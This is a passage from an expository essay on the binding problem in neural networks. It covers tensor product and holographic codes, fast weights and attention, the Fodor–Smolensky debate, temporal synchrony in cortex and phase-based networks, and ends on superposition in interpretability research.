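and the sentence with "because" can be cause ⊛ clause 1 + effect ⊛ clause 2, all over the same units.

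The compression makes unbinding inexact. To find the agent, the network convolves the clause with a copy of the agent pattern that keeps the first unit in place and reverses the order of the rest. With long random patterns, the result is John's pattern plus noise. The network then needs a clean-up memory, which stores the pattern for every known item and returns the one closest to the noisy result.

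Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes, also from the 1990s, use the same approach with long random strings of 0s and 1s. Binding two strings gives a 1 at each position where they differ and a 0 where they agree. Binding the result with the role's string recovers the filler's string exactly. To store several pairs, the network takes a majority vote across their bound strings at each position.

Suppose a majority vote at each position combines three role-filler pairs into one string of 1,000 bits. The result differs from a given pair only where the other two pairs both disagree with it, which happens at about a quarter of the positions. After unbinding, the string therefore matches the right filler at about 750 positions. It matches an unrelated string at about 500, with a standard deviation of 16, so the clean-up memory can easily identify the right filler.

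Both kinds of binding give the same result in either order. John ⊛ Mary equals Mary ⊛ John, so binding lover directly to loved would again give "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" the same code. The outer product avoids this because swapping the patterns swaps the grid's rows and columns. A fixed-length code can avoid it by using explicit roles, as in the clause above, or by shuffling the units of one pattern in a fixed way before binding.

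### How many pairs fit

The capacity is easiest to work out for a variant in which each unit is +1 or −1 and binding multiplies the two patterns unit by unit. Suppose N units hold the sum of M pairs, and the clean-up memory has D items. Multiplying the sum by one role gives the right filler plus M − 1 patterns that look random. The dot product of this result with an item in memory averages N for the right filler and 0 for any other item. The difference between the two dot products has a standard deviation of √(N(2M − 1)).

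The chance that some wrong item comes out ahead is therefore at most about (D/2) × e^(−N/(2(2M − 1))). Setting this chance to a tolerable error rate ε and solving for M gives

M ≈ ½ + N / (4 ln(D/2ε)).

With 1,000 units, 1,000 items in the clean-up memory and an error rate of 1 per cent, M is about 23 pairs. M grows in proportion to the number of units and falls slowly as the number of items grows. With a million items, the same units would hold about 14 pairs. Circular convolution holds slightly fewer, because its inexact unbinding adds about as much noise as one more pair.

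Smolensky's estimate for tensor products with random roles looks much lower because it adds up the sizes of the intrusions as if none of them cancelled. With N role units, this total reaches the size of the right filler at about √(π(N − 1)/2) + 1 bindings, which is 13 for 100 role units. Smolensky notes that the intrusions partly cancel. If the fillers are unrelated to one another, the number of bindings needed for the intrusions to reach the size of the right filler therefore grows in proportion to N.

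Compression does not increase capacity per unit. A tensor product of 32 filler units and 32 role units uses 1,024 binding units and can hold 32 pairs exactly if the roles are linearly independent. A fixed length has the advantage that a nested structure needs no more units than a flat one, although it uses more of the capacity. A newly composed clause is not in the clean-up memory, so when the network unbinds it from a longer sentence, it has to retrieve a filler such as John from a noisy copy of the clause.

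### Bindings stored in temporary weights

A grid with one number for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit has the same shape as the set of connection weights between them. Smolensky points out that Hebb's learning rule also adds up outer products, since it strengthens each connection in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. A network could therefore store its bindings in weights and leave its activity vector free for other things.

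Ordinary weights change too slowly to hold temporary bindings. In Hinton and Plaut's *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), each connection has a slow weight for long-term knowledge and a fast weight that decays towards zero, and the effective weight is their sum. The possible uses they list include temporary binding of features, which they credit to von der Malsburg and Feldman, and recursion. For recursion, a network could store its current state in the fast weights, use the same units for a subtask, and then reconstruct the state. This would also help with the question about John's father, where the network has to produce the father without losing John.

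In Hinton and Plaut's experiment, a network learned 100 random associations and then five new ones, which disturbed the old ones. When it rehearsed only ten of the old associations, the other 90 at first recovered almost as well, because each association was spread over many weights and rehearsal pushed all those weights back towards their old values. The experiment supports the idea of fast weights as a temporary overlay on long-term knowledge, but it did not test binding, because Hinton and Plaut set the fast weights by error correction.

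To use fast weights for binding, a network can update them with an outer product at each step:

W ← λW + filler ⊗ role,

where λ is a number slightly below 1 that makes old bindings fade. If λ is 0.9, a binding has about 35 per cent of its strength left after ten steps. Ignoring the decay, sending a query pattern q through these weights gives

filler₁ × (role₁ · q) + filler₂ × (role₂ · q) + …

This is close to what the attention layer of a current language model does. For each word, the layer computes a query vector, compares it with the key vector of every word so far, and adds up those words' value vectors, weighted by how well their keys match the query. In 2021 Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that a simplified version called linear attention performs the same computation as reading from fast weights, with keys as roles and values as fillers. Schmidhuber had proposed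 networks that program their own fast weights in the early 1990s.

Unlike linear attention, standard attention passes the match scores through the softmax function, which exaggerates the differences between them. If the right value scores 1 and the wrong one 0.3, multiplying the scores by ten before applying softmax gives weights of 0.999 and 0.001. Softmax therefore removes most of the interference from the wrong value, much as a clean-up memory would. Standard attention also stores every key and value separately and adds values only when it reads them. This avoids crosstalk in storage but takes more memory as the text gets longer. Linear attention adds the products of keys and values into one grid of fixed size, so it has the capacity limits of any tensor product.

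Networks might also learn something like a tensor product without being designed to. McCoy (2025) presents this hypothesis and a test of it, first published in 2019 with Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Smolensky. The test trains a tensor product code, followed by a linear map, to reproduce the vectors of an existing network. If the code can reproduce them, the vectors have roughly that structure. In 2019 this worked well for recurrent networks trained to reproduce sequences of digits. For four models that encoded ordinary sentences, a bag of words, which ignores order, did nearly as well.

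A bag of words is itself a tensor product code in which every word has the same role, so a good fit is evidence of binding only if it is clearly better than the fit without distinct roles. Some language models appear to keep track of pairs by adding a shared tag to both members, without multiplying anything.

### Whether the product has parts

In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that Smolensky's method did not meet the challenge. In a sentence on paper or in a computer's memory, the symbol "John" is physically present whenever "John loves Mary" is. In a tensor product, the only active units are binding units, and John's own pattern need not be active anywhere. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a part that is not there cannot cause anything, so it cannot explain why thought is systematic. They also demanded more than a network that happens to be systematic. According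 to Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, their argument rests on a general principle of nomological necessity, meaning that systematicity has to follow as a matter of law. Hadley doubts that any existing connectionist system would do better if the analysis is right.

Smolensky's answer was that the parts are present in superposition and that a network can act on them without first extracting them. The 1990 paper proves this for trees, the branching structures that linguists use for sentences. For every tree, one fixed set of weights turns the pattern for the whole tree into the pattern for its right branch in one step. If the left branch is "John" and the right branch is "loves Mary", the output is the pattern for "loves Mary", and replacing Mary with Sally in the input makes the same replacement in the output. Mary therefore seems to affect the output as a part of the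 tree, even though no group of units stands for Mary alone.

The dispute continued for years. Smolensky's reply to the 1990 article ran to 67 pages, and McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, gave only a partial response for lack of space. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still held that Smolensky's solution failed. He objected that the vectors only encode trees, so an explanation that relies on the trees' structure relies on something the network does not contain.

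Smolensky has the better of the argument over whether networks can represent structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that there seemed to be no way to get the force of structured symbols in a connectionist architecture except by implementing a symbol processor. Smolensky's tensor product distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", uses the same pattern for John in both, and lets ordinary weights operate on the result. Whether John's pattern is "really" present matters much less if every operation that uses it can access it.

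The demand for a law is harder to meet. If a network can bind any filler to any role by the same multiplication, and it can represent John loving the girl, it can also represent the girl loving John. But nothing in connectionism requires a network to bind this way. Symbol systems don't guarantee this ability either. A grammar could allow "John" only as a subject and "the girl" only as an object and still build its sentences out of parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves cite evidence that children never treat subject and object phrases as having different structures, but that is a fact about human grammar and does not follow from having symbols.

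Being able to represent a new combination is also not the same as responding to it correctly. The similarity between two bindings is the product of the similarities of their parts:

(John ⊗ agent) · (John ⊗ patient) = (John · John) × (agent · patient).

If the roles are orthogonal, the patterns for John as agent and John as patient are orthogonal too, so what a linear readout learns about one does not carry over to the other. If the roles overlap by 0.3, some of the learning carries over, but unbinding with the role patterns themselves returns the right filler plus 0.3 times the wrong one. A network can avoid this trade-off by unbinding John first and then applying what it has learned about John, but it has to learn to do so.

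Fodor and Pylyshyn also worried that a successful network would merely implement a symbol system. Smolensky (2012) describes a framework in which networks compute a class of recursive symbolic functions, but their actual performance is statistical and imperfect. On this view the symbolic description is only approximately true, and the errors should show where it is wrong. A tensor product with overlapping roles should confuse similar roles more often than dissimilar ones, and its accuracy should decline gradually as it holds more bindings. A symbol processor could produce the same errors, but explaining them would require extra assumptions about its hardware.

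## Temporal synchrony: binding by firing together

Role-filler binding keeps pairings distinct by multiplying patterns, which takes either many more units or a compression that adds noise. Temporal synchrony, the remedy in von der Malsburg's 1981 report, needs neither. The same units represent a feature in every combination, and only their firing times change.

### Timing as a second signal

A nerve cell sends spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all much alike. Two cells with the same firing rate can send their spikes together or at unrelated moments. Von der Malsburg treated this timing as a second variable alongside the rate. In his scheme, a cell's firing rate indicates that a feature is present, and agreement in timing between two cells indicates that their features belong together.

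Suppose the units for red, blue, square and circle each fire once per 25-millisecond cycle, and each object has its own 5-millisecond window within the cycle.

| Scene | First window | Second window | Total over the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Red circle, blue square | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

The totals are the same, as in any additive code, but the windows differ, because each holds only one object.

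Whether the brain can use the difference depends on how long the receiving cells add up their input. Take the red-square detector, with weights (1, 0, 1, 0) and a threshold of 1.5. If it responds only to spikes that arrive within the same few milliseconds, it gets 2 in the first window of the first scene and fires. In the scene with swapped colours, it gets 1 in each window and stays silent. If it adds up its input over all 25 milliseconds, it gets 2 from both scenes and wrongly signals a red square in the second.

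### Connections that switch on and off

The 1981 theory also made the connections between cells change quickly, a process von der Malsburg called synaptic modulation. The weight of a connection is a product,

w = a × s,

where s is the permanent strength, which changes slowly with learning, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that can change within a fraction of a second. If the fine timing of two cells agrees, a moves towards 1. If both cells are active but their timing is unrelated, a moves towards 0, which switches the connection off for the time being. When the cells fall silent, a drifts back to a resting value. With s at 0.5 and a resting value of 0.4, for example, the connection normally has a weight of 0.2. Agreement can raise it to 0.5 and disagreement can lower it to 0, but it never exceeds the strength that long-term learning has given it.

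Synchrony and connection strength reinforce each other. When cells begin to fire together, the connection between them strengthens, which synchronizes them further. Cells that fire at different times lose the connection that might have synchronized them. Small initial differences therefore grow until the active cells have split into groups, with working connections only within each group.

A group forms around an object only if the permanent connections already favour cells likely to belong to the same object. In a later visual model by von der Malsburg and Joachim Buhmann, each cell responds to one kind of feature at one position, and two cells excite each other if they share the feature or the position. Inhibitory cells stop the whole field from falling into a single rhythm. Suppose the model receives a red, striped figure on a green, plain background. The cells for red at different points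 of the figure synchronise, and so do the cells for stripes. These two sets join only because the cells for red and for stripes at the same point also excite each other. The background cells form their own group in the same way, and connections across the border weaken.

### How much fits into one thought

Spike timing can carry only a limited amount of information in the time available. Von der Malsburg estimated that an elementary thought lasts 200 to 400 milliseconds and that cells can time their spikes to within a few milliseconds. With windows of 5 milliseconds, one thought contains 40 to 80 distinguishable moments.

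The 1981 theory needed correlations but not a regular rhythm. Most later models added a rhythm, which makes the capacity easy to work out. A cycle of 25 milliseconds, or 40 cycles a second, has room for

25 / 5 = 5

objects. If cells kept time only to within 10 milliseconds, the same cycle would hold two. A slower rhythm has more room, ten objects for a cycle of 50 milliseconds, but it repeats only four to eight times during a thought instead of eight to sixteen.

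Repetition matters because cells sometimes fire together by chance. If two unrelated cells each fired in a random window of every cycle, they would fire together in eight cycles in a row only about three times in a million. But many cells in the cortex fire far less often than once a cycle. A cell with ten spikes a second fires two to four times during a thought, and two unrelated cells with two spikes each would match on both about one time in 25. Synchrony between a single pair of cells is therefore weak evidence that two features belong together, so the theory requires whole groups of cells to fire in step.

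### Separating voices and odours

The first working demonstration was a model of hearing, which von der Malsburg and Werner Schneider published in 1986. Four decades after the 1981 report, von der Malsburg described it as an attempt to give an abstract theory a simple, concrete application. The model addressed the cocktail party problem, in which a listener has to follow one voice among several. The inner ear splits sound into frequencies, so the parts of all the voices arrive mixed, and the brain has to work out which frequencies came from the same speaker.

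The artificial input overlaid the spectra of several voices. Each voice consisted of multiples of its own fundamental frequency, and all its components grew louder and softer together. Each excitatory cell responded to one frequency with regular bursts and could excite the others, while a pool of inhibitory cells damped all the excitatory cells. The connection between two cells strengthened when their activity was positively correlated and weakened when it was negatively correlated. Components that started at the same moment initiated this process. Eventually, the cells for one voice oscillated in perfect synchrony and out of step with the cells for the others.

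Von der Malsburg concedes that the model used only one kind of evidence, timing in the sound itself, and no memory. A 1990 model of smell that he co-authored relied on memory instead. It had stored individual odours by strengthening the connections between all the cells that responded to each one. When it received a mixture of a few known odours, the cells for each odour fired in synchrony with one another but out of synchrony with the cells for the other odours. Like Rosenblatt's feedback network, this model can separate only what it has already learned.

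### Objects made of parts, and rules with variables

John Hummel and Irving Biederman used synchrony in 1992 to recognize shapes in line drawings. Their network describes an object as a few simple volumes, such as a cone on top of a brick. Special links between its edge-detecting units pass on timing but not excitation. They synchronize edges that line up or meet at a corner, so that the edges of each volume fire together. Other units represent properties such as a curved cross-section, and relations such as "above". For a cone on a brick, the cone's properties fire together with "above", and the brick's properties fire at another moment with "below". A brick on a cone activates the same units, grouped differently. After learning an object from one view, the network could recognize it from other views that showed the same parts. When two volumes happened to fire together, the network could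 not tell which properties belonged to which.

In 1993 Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde applied temporal synchrony to reasoning in a network they called SHRUTI. The network has a unit for each role, including giver, recipient and gift for "give", and owner and possession for "own". Connections from recipient to owner and from gift to possession encode the rule that a person who is given something owns it. To represent "John gave Mary the book", the unit for John fires in step with giver, Mary's with recipient and the book's with gift, each pair in its own time window. The connections preserve this timing, so the owner unit begins to fire in Mary's window and the possession unit in the book's. The network thus infers that Mary owns the book without needing a dedicated unit for Mary as an owner.

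Many rules can pass on rhythms at the same time, so the time to reach a conclusion depends on the length of the chain of rules, not on the number of rules in the network. Shastri and Ajjanagadde argued that such a network could hold millions of facts and rules and still draw certain inferences in a few hundred milliseconds. They also derived a limit on human reasoning from the timing of cells. One inference can involve only as many people or things as there are windows in the slowest rhythm that cells can sustain, and they put that number at about ten at most.

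Hummel and Keith Holyoak built a model of analogy called LISA in 1997. It represents "John loves Mary" by having John fire with the lover role, and then Mary with the loved role. John, Mary and the roles are patterns over shared units for meaning, so a story about another couple activates similar patterns in the same order, and the model learns which characters correspond. It holds about four to six role-filler pairs in working memory at a time. LISA uses synchrony to think about facts, but synchrony vanishes when the activity stops, so the model stores facts in long-term memory by conjunctive coding, with units that each stand for one role with one filler.

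Thomas Burwick studied oscillating networks whose stored patterns overlap. Excitation alone tends to pull all the active units into one rhythm, because the shared units connect the patterns. In papers published in 2007 and 2008, Burwick added a mechanism called acceleration, which speeds up a unit's rhythm when its input is stronger or more coherent. A pattern that is more fully present therefore runs faster than its competitors, and they can't stay synchronized with it. That pattern becomes coherent, including the units it shares with others, while the overlapping patterns lose their coherence. The network separates the patterns without special inhibition, but it does so mostly by selecting one, so it doesn't hold several complete patterns at once.

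### Recordings from the visual cortex

The theory predicts that cells responding to different parts of a scene will fire in synchrony when those parts belong to one object, and that the same cells will stop doing so when the parts belong to two objects.

Charles Gray, Peter König, Andreas Engel and Wolf Singer tested this in 1989 in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats. They recorded from two places about 7 millimetres apart, whose cells responded to separate areas of the visual field and preferred the same orientation. When two bars of light crossed the two areas in opposite directions, the responses were not synchronized. Two bars moving in the same direction produced weak synchrony, and one long bar moving across both areas produced strong synchrony, on average with no delay between the two places. The cells fired in a rhythm of 40 to 60 cycles a second, which matches the rhythm assumed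 in the capacity estimate of five objects.

The result fits the theory well but has another possible explanation. A long bar also stimulates the cells between the two places, and those cells could pass a rhythm from one place to the other whether or not the brain uses it for grouping.

Andreas Kreiter and Singer addressed part of this concern in 1996 with awake macaques. They recorded from pairs of cells in a motion area, choosing cells with overlapping receptive fields but different preferred directions. The two cells tended to fire in synchrony when one bar drove both, but the synchrony was weak or absent when two bars drove them, each moving in the direction one cell preferred.

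Later tests of perceptual grouping went against the theory. In 1998 Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse showed monkeys a textured figure on a textured background. Pairs of cells in the primary visual cortex were no more synchronous when both responded to the same region than when one responded to the figure and the other to the background. In 2003 Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner used overlapping gratings, which people see either as one moving pattern or as two surfaces sliding over each other. Synchrony in the macaque motion area did not depend on which of these percepts the display produced.

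In 2004 Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse trained monkeys to decide which pieces of contour belonged together. Synchrony was unrelated to the grouping, but firing rates did depend on it, because cells fired more when they responded to the object the monkey was attending to.

In 2010, Supratim Ray and John Maunsell found that the rhythm's frequency rose with stimulus contrast in awake macaques. When contrast varied across a large stimulus, groups of cells only 400 micrometres apart oscillated at different frequencies. Two cells oscillating at 40 and 50 cycles a second drift a full cycle apart every 100 milliseconds, so they can't stay in the same time window for as long as a thought lasts. Real objects usually have bright and dark parts, so cells responding to different parts of the same object would fall out of synchrony.

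The positive results show that synchrony can depend on how the parts of a stimulus relate to one another, but they don't show that the brain relies on synchrony for binding. The experiments in which animals grouped parts count against this claim. Huang and colleagues (2026) still call the brain's method of binding largely an open problem.

### Whether cells can read the timing

In 1999 Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon published the best-known attack on the theory in a special issue of *Neuron*. One of their main arguments was that a receiving cell in the cortex has thousands of incoming connections, so spikes from unrelated cells constantly arrive close together.

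A rough calculation shows how serious this objection is. Suppose a cell has 1,000 excitatory inputs, each firing ten spikes a second. In any 5 milliseconds it receives 50 spikes on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. Ten synchronized inputs would add only a little more than this usual variation, but fifty would double the input and be easily detectable. The objection is therefore strong against codes that depend on a few synchronous cells and weaker against codes that use large groups. Large groups, however, need more cells, which offsets some of the saving that synchrony was supposed to provide.

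Shadlen and Movshon also challenged supporters to show synchrony extending across a whole object. According to von der Malsburg, nobody did, and this discredited the idea for many. He complains that researchers then lost interest in the binding problem as well as in this solution to it. They also never tested the other half of the 1981 proposal, the fast changes in connection strength, probably because these are so hard to measure in a living brain.

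### What brings the cells into step

Shadlen and Movshon's other main argument is that synchrony marks a grouping but does not explain how the brain finds it. Before the cells for a square can fire together, something must determine which edges belong to the square, and that is a large part of the binding problem.

The models partly meet this objection. The feedback loop between timing and connections finds groups from cues such as a common onset, a shared colour or edges that line up. But each model succeeds only where its cues are sufficient. The voices in the 1986 model all had onsets that made them easy to separate, whereas no single cue covers all the visible parts of a cat behind a fence. The objection also applies only to finding the objects, and synchrony could still keep the features of different objects apart once they are found.

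Finding groups can also take too long. Von der Malsburg reports that a face recognition model which matched an image to stored faces through correlated activity would need 10 to 100 seconds at realistic speeds, because each cloud of activity takes 5 to 10 milliseconds to form. Later versions therefore stored the connection patterns that the slow process had built and switched on the right ones directly. In these versions, synchrony helps the network form new connections, and the active connections represent the binding.

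Von der Malsburg (2018) defends the same position for the whole brain in *Concerning the Neuronal Code*. On this view, the state of the brain is the set of active cells and active connections, and the connections switch on and off as fast as the cells do. One way to build this is to give each feature several cells that respond to the same thing but connect to different partners. Inhibition lets only one of them fire, and which one fires determines the network the feature joins. Because the identity of the active cell shows what the feature belongs to, this scheme is closer to conjunctive coding than to the original theory.

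### Objects that share a feature

Liat Goldfarb and Anne Treisman raised a logical problem that appears when objects share some of their features. Suppose a network with one unit for each colour and shape represents a red square, a red circle and a blue circle. The red unit must fire with the square unit for the first object and with the circle unit for the second, and the circle unit must fire with the blue unit for the third. If each unit fires once in a cycle, all four fire together, and the code no longer distinguishes the objects.

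The obvious reply is that a unit may fire more than once in each cycle.

| Window | Units that fire | Object |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red, square | Red square |
| Second | Red, circle | Red circle |
| Third | Blue, circle | Blue circle |

This code is unambiguous. Hummel and Holyoak's model uses it, with the same units for meaning firing again for each object they describe. But a unit must fire more often when several objects share its feature. If five objects are all red, the unit for red fires in every 5-millisecond window, or 200 times a second, which is more than most cells in the cortex sustain. A group of red cells could divide the windows among themselves, but each object would then have its own red cells, and the code would no longer reuse one set for every object.

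The problem is mildest in the early visual cortex, where cells respond to a colour or an edge at a particular place. Red on the left and red on the right activate different cells there, so each can join its own group. The problem is more serious for units that respond to a feature wherever it occurs, and the binding problem is also hardest for these units.

### Who is bound to what

The psychologist Bradley Love also points out, in *Utilizing Time*, that when a slot and its filler fire together, nothing in the timing shows which is the slot. Love therefore regards synchrony as a way to group things and thinks that binding needs more. The ambiguity does little harm in "John loves Mary", because the lover role and John are different kinds of unit, but it causes trouble when one item must be both slot and filler. If A takes B as its filler and B takes C, then B fires with A as a filler and with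 C as a slot, and some extra controller has to keep track of B's change of role.

Love's alternative uses the order of firing. Each unit fires at partly random intervals, and if A binds B, a spike from A makes B fire a little sooner. Over many spikes, B follows A more often than A follows B, and this difference shows the direction of the binding. B can then be the filler of A and the slot for C at the same time. In simulations of trees up to three levels deep with up to three branches at each node, deeper and bushier trees took longer to represent correctly.

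The drawback is speed. The simulations ran for up to 2,500 time steps, in which a unit left alone would fire roughly 400 times. At 40 spikes a second, that would take ten seconds, while a thought takes 200 to 400 milliseconds. Stronger connections would give clearer evidence sooner, but Love deliberately kept them weak to make the test strict.

### Artificial networks with phases

Current artificial networks usually do not simulate spikes. Some replace timing with a phase, an angle that shows where in its cycle a unit fires. A unit's magnitude then shows how strongly a feature is present, and its phase shows which object the feature belongs to. Signals at the same phase add up, and signals at opposite phases cancel. If the units for red and square are both active at strength 1, a unit that adds their signals gets 2 when they share a phase, and 0 when they belong to different objects and have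 opposite phases.

Cancelling gives an input at the opposite phase the same effect as an inhibitory one. Many of these networks solve this problem with a gate that averages two totals, one that takes the phases into account and one that ignores them. Suppose a unit receives two inputs of strength 1. If they have the same phase, the unit's response is 2. If they have opposite phases, the totals are 0 and 2, and the unit responds with their average, 1, as if the second input were absent. If they share a phase but the second has a weight of −1, both totals are 0 and so is the response. With the gate, inputs from other objects therefore don't count as evidence against the unit's own object.

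Gopalakrishnan, Stanić and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Complex-Weighted Autoencoders for Unsupervised Object Discovery*, dropped the gate and gave the weights phases as well. Their network, SynCx, is trained only to reproduce its input image through a narrow middle layer. The pixels of an object are easier to compress together than separately, so training favors giving them related phases. The network starts from random phases and passes them through the same layers several times, which lets it resolve cases that are ambiguous within any small patch of the image. For example, a horizontal bar meeting a vertical one may be part of a letter T or the place where one square covers another, and only the surroundings show which.

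They scored networks by how well the groups matched the true objects, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Tetrominoes contains coloured blocks, dSprites flat shapes, and CLEVR rendered scenes of simple solids. The table also includes three earlier networks with phases: a complex-valued autoencoder, a version with an extra training objective, and Rotating Features, which replaces the angle with a direction in a space of several dimensions. The comparison is slot attention, which gives each object its own vector.

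| Network | Tetrominoes | dSprites | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex-valued autoencoder | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| The same with an extra objective | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Rotating Features | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| SynCx | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Slot attention | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The networks with phases come close to slot attention on the flat images but fall well short on CLEVR. Part of their success comes from colour. On a grey version of CLEVR, the score of Rotating Features fell from 0.65 to 0.22 and that of SynCx from 0.59 to 0.45. Rotating Features also tended to merge objects of the same colour, as one would expect if it had learned a shortcut rather than a general way to find objects. Removing the narrow middle layer of SynCx made it copy the images more accurately but lowered its score on Tetrominoes from 0.89 to 0.10.

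Other networks add an explicit rule that pulls phases together, taken from a model of coupled oscillators by the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto. Each oscillator's phase θᵢ changes at the rate

ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

where ωᵢ is its natural speed and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. If Jᵢⱼ is positive and j is slightly ahead, the sine is positive and i speeds up to catch j. If Jᵢⱼ is negative, the two push each other apart.

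Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics*, used this rule in the first layer of an image classifier. When the network was shown two overlapping handwritten digits, its units settled into two groups at nearly opposite phases. Two 9s in different images could get different phases, as the theory requires, because phase marks membership of a group rather than a type of object. The network classified the digits better than comparable networks without the rule, and feedback from later layers improved the grouping. However, the groups did not emerge from the connections unaided, because training rewarded the network for matching phases within each digit and opposing phases between digits.

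The connections must push some oscillators out of sync as well as pull others into sync. *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026) describes a network of spiking units that grouped the pieces of broken-up shapes. When the researchers removed the special connections and the time lag between units, all the units fired in one rhythm and the objects merged.

The largest test so far is of AKOrN, a network introduced in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024). Its oscillators are directions in a space of several dimensions, and an attention layer sets the connections between them according to the image. On CLEVRTex, a version of CLEVR with complex textures, AKOrN scored 0.885 and the best slot-based network scored 0.929. AKOrN was slightly ahead of the slot-based networks on unfamiliar shapes and materials (0.877 against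 0.865) but behind on objects camouflaged against their background (0.770 against 0.862).

Miyato and colleagues also tested AKOrN on photographs, after training it on a large general collection of images. They measured how much each object's true outline overlapped with the best-matching group. AKOrN scored 52.0 per cent on the Pascal VOC collection, the highest of the networks they compared, but 31.3 per cent on the more crowded COCO scenes, where the best network scored 35.0. One weakness they mention is that each oscillator has a fixed length, so it can show what a feature belongs to but not whether the feature is present. They therefore expect the network to do badly on tasks that require memory for events.

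Nearly all these networks rely on an outside program to sort their continuously varying phases into groups, usually with a standard clustering method, to show which pixels form an object. Clustering is hardest where objects overlap, because features there drift away from the centre of either group. *OrthoRF* (Touska, Fagginger Auer and colleagues, 2026) modifies Rotating Features to remove the clustering step. The network makes directions compete for each feature and penalizes overlap between directions, so that each object takes a direction at right angles to the others.

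On scenes with two to four simple shapes, OrthoRF scored 0.833, Rotating Features 0.744 and AKOrN 0.713. On another set of four overlapping shapes, OrthoRF also recovered the hidden parts. With five directions, its outlines overlapped the complete shapes by about 98 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for Rotating Features. OrthoRF can assign a pixel to two objects, which clustering cannot do. The tests used simple images without colour, and Touska and colleagues list the poor performance of Rotating Features on colour images among the problems still to solve.

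OrthoRF's gain comes with the loss of one of synchrony's attractions. Each object occupies its own direction and the network applies the same weights to every direction, so the code amounts to a separate block of units for each object, with the same weights in every block. It can hold only as many objects as it has directions. With three directions and four shapes, OrthoRF scored 0.653, while ordinary Rotating Features, whose objects can share directions, scored 0.937.

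## Superposition in today's sense, and what the old problem predicts

In most examples of the binding problem, a layer has enough units to give each feature its own direction, and the problem arises only when several objects are present. Interpretability researchers face a different problem, because a language model seems to need far more features than any of its layers has dimensions. "Superposition" is now the usual name for how networks represent all these features in so few dimensions.

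### Storing more features than dimensions

Nelson Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The input x is a list of features, most of which are 0 at any moment. The network squeezes the list into a layer h with fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. To reconstruct a feature, the network takes a weighted sum of h's entries, using that feature's column as the weights. It then adds a constant b (the bias) and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

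In the smallest case, the network stores two features in one dimension, with weights 1 and −1. If only the first feature is active, the hidden value h is 1 and the weighted sums are 1 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both outputs are correct. If both features are active, h is 0 and the network detects neither.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out when this trick reduces error. If each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are on only once in 400 times, so the total squared error averages 0.005. A network that stored one feature perfectly and ignored the other would average 0.05. The ReLU is essential, because no weighted sum of h can explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rarely the two coincide.

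With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. When they were active all the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. An active feature in a regular pentagon adds 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours and −0.81 to those of the other two. ReLU removes the negative errors, a negative bias removes the positive ones, and larger weights make up for what the bias subtracts from the true signal.

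### Where the two senses meet

| | Older sense | Interpretability sense |
|---|---|---|
| What overlaps | The patterns of items that are active at the same time | The directions of all the features a layer can represent |
| When it happens | Two or more items are active over the same units | There are more features than dimensions |
| Example without the other | Red, blue, square and circle on four units, all active | Thousands of features in a hundred dimensions, one active at a time |
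| What can go wrong | Lost pairings and crosstalk | Crosstalk |

Olah's distinction between two kinds of distributed code explains the last row. Lost pairings come from building items out of shared features, and crosstalk comes from packing many features into few units. A network can do either without the other, but a language model probably does both.

Both senses of superposition apply when several features are active in a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions add together, as in the older sense, and because the directions are not at right angles, each active feature disturbs the readings of the others.

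The size of the disturbance is easy to estimate if the directions are random and have length 1. The squares of a unit vector's components along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. One of those axes can be the direction of the feature being read, so the squared overlap between two random directions also averages 1/d. Positive and negative overlaps are equally likely. If k other features are active at strength 1, their independent errors add up to a total with variance k/d, and its typical size is

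√(k/d).

With 10 other active features and 1,000 dimensions, this is √0.01 = 0.1, compared with a true signal of 1. The table shows how many absent features would be mistaken for present in a layer that stores a million features and counts a feature as present if its reading is above one half.

| Other active features | Disturbance, 1,000 dimensions | False readings | Disturbance, 4,000 dimensions | False readings |
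|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | About 0.3 | 0.05 | None |
| 40 | 0.20 | About 6,000 | 0.10 | About 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.32 | About 57,000 | 0.16 | About 800 |

Choosing the directions more carefully than at random would hardly help. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap of any set of unit directions. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that bound means the average squared overlap cannot fall below 0.00099, and random directions already achieve 0.001. A network can do better only by using which features tend to be active together.

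The estimate applies to a typical combination of active features, in which positive and negative errors partly cancel, so a width proportional to k keeps the disturbance constant. Garg and colleagues find that the width must grow nearly as the square of k because they require every possible combination to be readable, including those in which all the errors have the same sign.

If the old argument applies to networks that store features this way, four things should follow:

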